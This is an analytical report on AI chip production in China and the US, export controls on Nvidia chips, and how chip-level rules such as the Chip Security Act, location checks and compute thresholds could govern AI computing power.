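The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate that Nvidia will ship 10.1 million chips in 2027 may be too high. DIGITIMES expects about 8.6 million, but using that figure would only raise Huawei's share in the high case from 2% to about 2.4%.

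Most of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei comes from performance per chip. Nvidia will ship about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and its average chip is nearly seven times as powerful. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's best at 4-bit arithmetic to 17.5 times as fast in 2027.

Huawei looks more competitive on price and memory. If its 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth. Huawei also connects up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, although distant chips in such a system can't all communicate at full speed.

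Chinese companies other than Huawei add fairly little computing power. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2025. Each has a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal 75,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese companies produce, which puts the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

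### Wafers, yield and memory

American and allied export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can't print transistors as densely as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

SMIC can still produce many of these less advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that a small part of this capacity would be enough to make more than a million Ascend dies a year.

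Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

*share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)*

Huawei's newer 950 chip is slower than its older 910C, probably because the 950's smaller dies let Huawei get more computing power from each wafer. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the 910C's dies of about 665 mm² would have a yield of 18%, and the 950's dies of about 400 mm² a yield of 35%. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get 3.3 times as many working dies from it. After accounting for the 950's lower speed, a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

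Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip output. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Until now Huawei has relied on a stockpile. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Those stacks were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in 2025.

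### Why the estimates differ

Forecasters disagree mainly about where Huawei will get memory. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips for 2026 as follows:

| Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| The old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis's figure for Chinese HBM was almost the same, at 250,000–300,000 chips. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory wouldn't suit leading models, but Huawei designed a chip around it, the 950PR, to process users' prompts. That takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

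Some forecasts also differ in what they count. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models. A 910C contains two dies, so mistaking dies for finished chips could nearly double the forecast. Estimates for 2024 and 2025 also depend on whether they include the 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for Huawei in violation of the controls.

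The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than in 2026, even though CXMT's HBM capacity should more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei also received ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, its 2028 output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. That is an implausible amount to smuggle, worth over $40 billion.

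### American policy since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, the A800 and H800, which the US government banned in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the even weaker H20 in February 2024. While these products were legal, they made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales.

In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China too, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. It allowed sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, but China then refused some imports. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

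Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, under a January 2026 rule, officials would review each application, exports to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and chips passing through the United States would face a 25% tariff.

Few H200 chips reached mainland China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several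 large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the October quarter but was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason. Epoch AI put the price of an H200 at $22,000–30,000 in 2025, so $2.4 billion would buy 80,000–109,000 of them. At those prices, the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $13–18 billion. Either Nvidia hasn't yet recorded most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

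The United States had also just restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in foreign data centres. They couldn't buy the best chips but could rent them abroad, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as a result. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. It is also about 220 B300s, or three NVL72 racks.

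National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting them to Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is American.

### China's effect on global forecasts

Nvidia's current guidance excludes China, which lowers it only slightly because China provided 2% of revenue in the October quarter. If those sales are also removed from the October quarter, the guidance implies that weekly revenue will grow 6.5% instead of 4%.

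If the Chinese market reopened, Nvidia's revenue forecast probably wouldn't rise by the full value of Chinese orders. While supply is short, an H200 for China uses packaging and memory that could go into other chips. The same reasoning applies to the new rental rule, which the bank Jefferies estimates could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 6–9% of what Nvidia's own forecast implies. Nvidia's Colette Kress expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting. She is probably right while the shortage lasts, but Jefferies' estimate would matter more if supply caught up.

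Nvidia's guidance excludes sales in China but still includes some Chinese demand. If a Malaysian data centre buys a chip and rents it to a Chinese company, the sale counts as outside China. Forecasts by location will therefore understate how much computing power Chinese companies use, though the new rule should reduce the difference.

Uncertainty about Huawei's output has little effect on forecasts of the world's new computing power. Its 1.5 million chips are about 9% of the accelerators DIGITIMES expects companies to ship in 2026, but only about 3% of the computing power.

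### How exports change the ratio between two countries

Suppose country A has 40 million H100-equivalents in use and country B has 4 million. Without exports, A's installed base grows 2.5-fold a year and B's grows 1.5-fold, so the ratio of A's base to B's rises by two-thirds each year (2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67). Now suppose A exports some chips to B during the first year. Factories are at full capacity, so every exported chip is one fewer for A. The table gives installed bases in millions.

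| Exports in year 1 | A and B after year 1 | Ratio | A and B after year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 6 | 16.7 | 250 and 9 | 27.8 |
| 0.6 million | 99.4 and 6.6 | 15.1 | 249.4 and 9.6 | 26.0 |
| 3 million | 97 and 9 | 10.8 | 247 and 12 | 20.6 |

Exporting 3 million reduces A's base by only 3% but increases B's by half, giving B the 9 million that it would otherwise have reached a year later. The effect on the ratio of A's base to B's then fades unless the exports continue and grow. To keep the ratio at 10, A would have to export 3.6 million in the first year and a total of 14.5 million by the end of the second.

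The Council on Foreign Relations used the same figure, 3 million, in its scenario for H200 exports in 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these exports would have provided more than three times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year. Even the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output.

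### Do controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese production?

Supporters of controls argue that computing power is American AI companies' main advantage, and that China can't replace imported chips soon. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. On this view, selling H200s to China gives up a lead for revenue that Nvidia could earn elsewhere.

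Critics answer that controls create a protected market for Huawei. ITIF, a think tank, argues that blocking even the H20 pushes China towards self-sufficiency and costs American companies revenue they need for research. Brookings, another think tank, describes how Huawei responded to losing access to American technology by developing its own, and in 2023 released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. If this investment succeeds, the controls will have helped Huawei supply the kind of chips they were meant to keep out of China.

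These arguments are partly about different periods. Until about 2028, extra customers can't help Huawei much, because it lacks the memory to make many more chips. Banning sales of Nvidia chips therefore reduces China's computing power without a matching rise in Chinese production. The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s, because new factories and manufacturing methods take years to produce results. For example, Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced transistors by stacking layers of logic, a method that should reach its Ascend chips in 2030. China can still import many of the tools this requires.

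Export controls may affect Huawei's software sooner than they affect Chinese chip output. That software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The controls force more Chinese developers to use Ascend, and the faults these developers report help Huawei improve the software.

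Selling China more chips probably wouldn't stop any of this. China refused the H20, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but Beijing then held back the much better H200 for months after Washington approved it. That suggests China wants its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, which weakens the claim that sales would keep it dependent on Nvidia. It also means that controls on finished chips accounted for less of the 2026 shortage than their supporters might think.

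Controls on memory and manufacturing equipment are harder for China to work around. By SemiAnalysis's figures, unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have let Huawei produce almost 4 million more H100-equivalents in 2026, a bigger gain than 3 million H200s would provide. Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the memory controls, but not those on lithography. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the think tank CSIS, nevertheless concludes that export controls can at best slow China's efforts.

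In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei's output would have to roughly double every year from 880,000 in 2026. Dean's assumptions imply that world shipments will grow more slowly, by 1.7-fold a year after 2027, so the gap could start to narrow before 2030. But the scenario assumes far more memory production than analysts expect. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and reaching the scenario's range from there would take at least a twelvefold increase in two years.

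## How soon rules on new chips would cover most computing power

Unsold chips are easier to regulate than chips already in use. A seller can add a feature or record the buyer before delivery, whereas a government would first have to find the old chips. At the recent growth rate, a rule on new chips alone would cover most of the world's AI computing power within about nine months of taking effect. But fast growth also means that a delay lets many more chips be sold before the rule starts, and those chips can stay in use for years. The US Congress will probably vote in December 2026 on one such rule, the Chip Security Act, which would apply only to exported chips.

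### The turnover formula

Suppose the installed base, measured in H100-equivalents, grows by a factor of g each year and no chips retire. If the base is 1 today, it was 1 ÷ g a year ago and g^(−T) T years ago. The rest has arrived since then:

*share added in the last T years = 1 − g^(−T)*

This is also the share that a rule on all new chips would cover T years after it took effect.

| Growth per year (g) | Covered after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to cover half |
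|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 7 months |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 9 months |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 23% | 41% | 54% | 32 months |

The first row uses Epoch AI's average growth rate since 2022, and the second is closer to the recent pace. The rules would cover half of computing power when the installed base has doubled, since the new chips would then provide as much as the old ones.

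Retirement speeds this up. If chips last L years and shipments also grow g-fold a year, the base contains only the chips shipped in the last L years, so the covered share is:

*(1 − g^(−T)) ÷ (1 − g^(−L))*

Assuming that chips last five years, which is within Epoch AI's range, raises coverage after two years from 84% to 85% at g = 2.5 and from 41% to 56% at g = 1.3. Retirement matters more when growth is slow because old chips then make up more of the total.

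All these shares are of computing power. Rules on new chips would cover a smaller share of chips, because new chips are faster. If the number of chips in use grew 1.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.5-fold, a one-year-old rule would cover 60% of the computing power but only 38% of the chips.

### What a delay costs

A rule starts to work when the first compliant chip ships, which may be long after a legislature passes the rule. If the wait is D years, coverage T years after the decision is 1 − g^(−(T − D)), and uncovered computing power grows by a factor of g^D during the wait. A two-year delay therefore multiplies uncovered computing power by about 11 at g = 3.3, but by only 1.7 at g = 1.3.

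At g = 3.3, the covered share reaches 91% two years after the first compliant chip ships, however long the delay was. But the extra uncovered chips remain until they wear out. Whether this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants to know who could train the most powerful models, the share is a good measure, because old chips soon become a small part of the total. If it is worried about something that takes a fixed amount of computing power, it should look at the absolute number of uncovered chips.

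A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, assuming they run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The roughly 50 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2026 could do about 1,700 such runs at once. Eleven times as many could do nearly 19,000.

The next table applies this to the earlier scenario in which computing power grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and spending on chips then stays flat. It assumes a rule that covers every new chip in the world.

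| Rule takes effect | Uncovered base at that date (H100-equivalents) | Covered by end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50 million | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Start of 2028 | 125 million | 48% | 70% | 84% |
| Start of 2029 | 235 million | none | 42% | 66% |
| Start of 2030 | 396 million | none | none | 39% |

The governance window is the period in which a rule could still reach most AI computing power. In this scenario, a rule would have to take effect by about the middle of 2029 to cover most of the total by the end of 2030. A later rule would eventually cover most of it too, since owners keep replacing chips, but not until after 2030.

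### Location checks, registers and hardware limits

Proposals for chip-level rules differ in how long the first compliant chip would take to arrive. A location check confirms that a chip is in the country where its buyer said it would be. In one version, the chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Software or firmware can run the check, so it does not have to wait for a new chip design.

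A sales register is even simpler. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by nineteen researchers, proposes an international register to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Auditors would check for missing chips. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, though the paper leaves open how best to add it.

The paper also describes rules that would need new hardware. One would limit how fast a chip can communicate outside an approved group, so that nobody could link enough chips to train a very large model. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed its licence. The researchers call such mechanisms "highly speculative" and haven't shown that they would work. If such a mechanism took three years to design, test and put into production, the amount of computing power without it would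 grow almost sixteenfold, assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year.

Some rules can also bring in older chips. If a fraction r of the old base can comply, through a software update or because the seller still has the sales records, coverage becomes:

*1 − (1 − r) × g^(−T)*

At g = 2.5, also covering half of the old chips would raise coverage after one year from 60% to 80%. Nvidia's sales records could probably supply much of the data for a register of old chips, at least for those still with their first buyer.

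Rules on the use of chips, such as the Commerce Department's November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, needn't wait for older chips to be replaced. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department license remote access more generally, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). But these rules depend on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are and reporting it truthfully, which is harder to check than a feature of the chip.

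### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported advanced AI chips. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China and cite a congressional report that DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

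By early December 2026 the measure was close to becoming law. The House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November added momentum to the push for chip restrictions.

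The best guide to the bill's likely contents is the version Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table shows the latest date for each step if the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
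| Final rule, and first checks on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

In the flat-spending scenario, the world would have about 125 million H100-equivalents when the first checks became compulsory and about 630 million by the deadline for the stronger ones.

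The bill's sponsors originally wanted the first checks within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) shows the change to one year. If installed computing power outside the United States grows 2.5-fold a year, the extra six months will leave about 1.6 times as much of it uncovered. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the delays and urges Americans to press the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines. Rehman has no legal training, but the dates in the bill support the complaint.

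Huizenga's version lets Commerce choose among several kinds of check, including site inspections, regular statements from a trusted American company that it still has all its chips, and location signals. Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and buyers. Rehman wants inspectors to arrive at random or at very short notice, which the bill doesn't require. The bill also allows the department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty.

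The largest gap is that the requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, so the Act can't cover most of the world's computing power if most of it is there. If a quarter of all new computing power went abroad, the 84% coverage in the table for a rule starting in 2028 would fall to 21%. But the Act might cover some older chips, because it also applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country.

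The checks now seem more likely to be technically feasible than they did in the spring. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. Nvidia probably wouldn't require customers to use software that it thought couldn't work, but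 the announcement doesn't show how well the software would resist tampering.

### Why it helps to have few suppliers

The usual argument for regulating AI through chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers identify four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- Detectability: large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually in large buildings.
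- Excludability: whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability: people can count chips and measure their speed.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies can make the best chips.

The chip industry is concentrated, so a government that wants every new chip to carry a check can deal with a few designers instead of every buyer. Those designers have a lot to lose if they break the rules, and a buyer who dislikes the check can't easily find another supplier. A secret factory for advanced chips would also be very hard to build, because only ASML makes the machines it would need.

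A regulator could check a register against factory output using De Vries-Gao's method of estimating shipments from packaging wafers. This would show roughly how many chips should be on the register each year. It would catch only large omissions, because his estimates for individual products differed from Epoch AI's by far more than a few percent.

Chip design has become less concentrated since 2024. The paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of all accelerators to fall to a third in 2027. Manufacturing remains concentrated, as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC. Huizenga's text places obligations on companies that design chips and exempts those that only manufacture them, so it doesn't target the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. This probably isn't a serious weakness yet, because a handful of designers still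 account for more than 90% of computing power.

Concentration makes rules easier to enforce, but it also gives suppliers political power and a strong reason to fight those rules. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign in 2025 that got an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

### Fixed training-compute thresholds

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level when the 2024 paper came out. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number, and the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, uses 10²⁵.

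More developers cross a fixed training-compute threshold as chips spread and become cheaper. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has recently, the same run will cost about $19 million in five years. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer whose largest run is now a hundredth of the threshold will cross it in a little over three years.

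Whether this is a problem depends on why the government chose the threshold. To regulate only the few leading companies, it would have to raise the threshold about fourfold a year to keep up with them. If it instead wanted to cover every model as capable as a 10²⁶-operation model was in 2023, it would have to lower the threshold, because better algorithms get the same results from fewer operations. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years.

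A threshold that counts only the computing power used in a model's initial training will also miss more of what makes the model capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after that training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce each answer. Thresholds still work as a cheap first filter, and the 2024 paper suggests that governments could rely more on direct tests of a model's abilities as the tests improve.

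A threshold therefore stays useful only for a short time unless someone keeps updating it. A law that let a regulator change the threshold would last longer than one that set it permanently, but developers would find it harder to predict what the law would cover in the future.

### A pause in training

A pause in training large models wouldn't stop the installed base of chips from growing if shipments continued. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, developers would have 1.6 times as much computing power after a six-month pause, 2.5 times as much after a year and 6.3 times as much after two. Companies could use the chips to serve customers during the pause, then move many of them to training at once when it ended. The first new models might therefore be a much larger improvement than usual.

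Without a pause, developers would have used the same chips to train larger models as the chips arrived, so a pause wouldn't necessarily make AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The danger is that governments and the public would have less time to adjust to each step after it ended, which makes their actions during the pause important. Fewer chips may also accumulate than the formula implies, since companies that couldn't train new models might order less.

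A pause would look better if it were combined with a rule on new chips. After a year of 2.5-fold growth, 60% of computing power would come from chips that had to comply with the rule, so governments could more easily check how companies used that computing power once training resumed.

Governments could also limit the build-up directly. The 2024 paper describes a "compute reserve" that would buy chips and release them gradually, a little like a petroleum reserve. In its example, buyers receive half of what they ordered over six months, and the reserve holds the rest for at least another six. If the reserve held half of the 75 million H100-equivalents expected in 2027, the computing power available to companies would grow 1.75-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold. But buying half of Nvidia's forecast sales for fiscal 2028 would cost about $370 billion, and the chips would lose value in storage.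 The researchers suggest renting them out for purposes that don't speed up AI development. They also say it isn't clear whether governments should have such sweeping power over the pace of a whole field.

### Objections and replies

Algorithmic progress weakens chip rules as well as thresholds. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then two years from now 50 million uncovered H100-equivalents could do what would take 450 million today. Covered chips benefit just as much, so uncovered chips don't gain a larger share of the world's effective computing power. That is reassuring if the concern is who leads in AI, but not if the concern is some dangerous ability that needs fewer chips every year. The 2024 paper acknowledges that governing computing power works less well for small uses, especially when anyone can download the model.

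Huizenga's text defines covered chips by their export-control classification, so it would include any exported TPU that met the technical criteria. A rule that named Nvidia's products would miss custom chips like these, which would be a serious gap. Chinese chips would not be covered, but Huawei makes only about 3% of the world's new computing power. If foreign chips became a real alternative, the requirement could drive buyers towards them. The text lets Commerce waive its requirements in that case, which would protect American sales but end the coverage.

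Older chips are a bigger concern, because someone could combine many of them. In the flat-spending scenario, the chips in use at the end of 2026 make up about a fifth of total computing power two years later. But even 1% of them would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 17 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Governments can still require reports on large clusters whatever the age of the chips, as Biden's order did. Most of the old chips also have known owners, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

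A software check probably costs little compared with the price of a chip, but handling false alarms may be expensive. Under Huizenga's text, the final rule may require companies to tell Commerce when a check can't rule out that a chip has gone to a forbidden country. If 5 million exported chips each had a 0.1% chance of failing a monthly check for innocent reasons, the department would have about 5,000 cases a month to investigate. The text gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting, which should remove many of these cases.

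The effect on privacy depends on what the rule collects. The location of a chip in a data centre reveals little about any individual, and the Act leaves out chips that aren't meant for data centres. Monitoring what the chips compute would be much more intrusive. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper, warns that governing computing power could create new risks for society. A spy could use a full register to find the world's most valuable computers, and a hacker who gained control of a remote off switch could shut them down. Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to require such a switch, but it does direct the department to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity if it develops stronger mechanisms.
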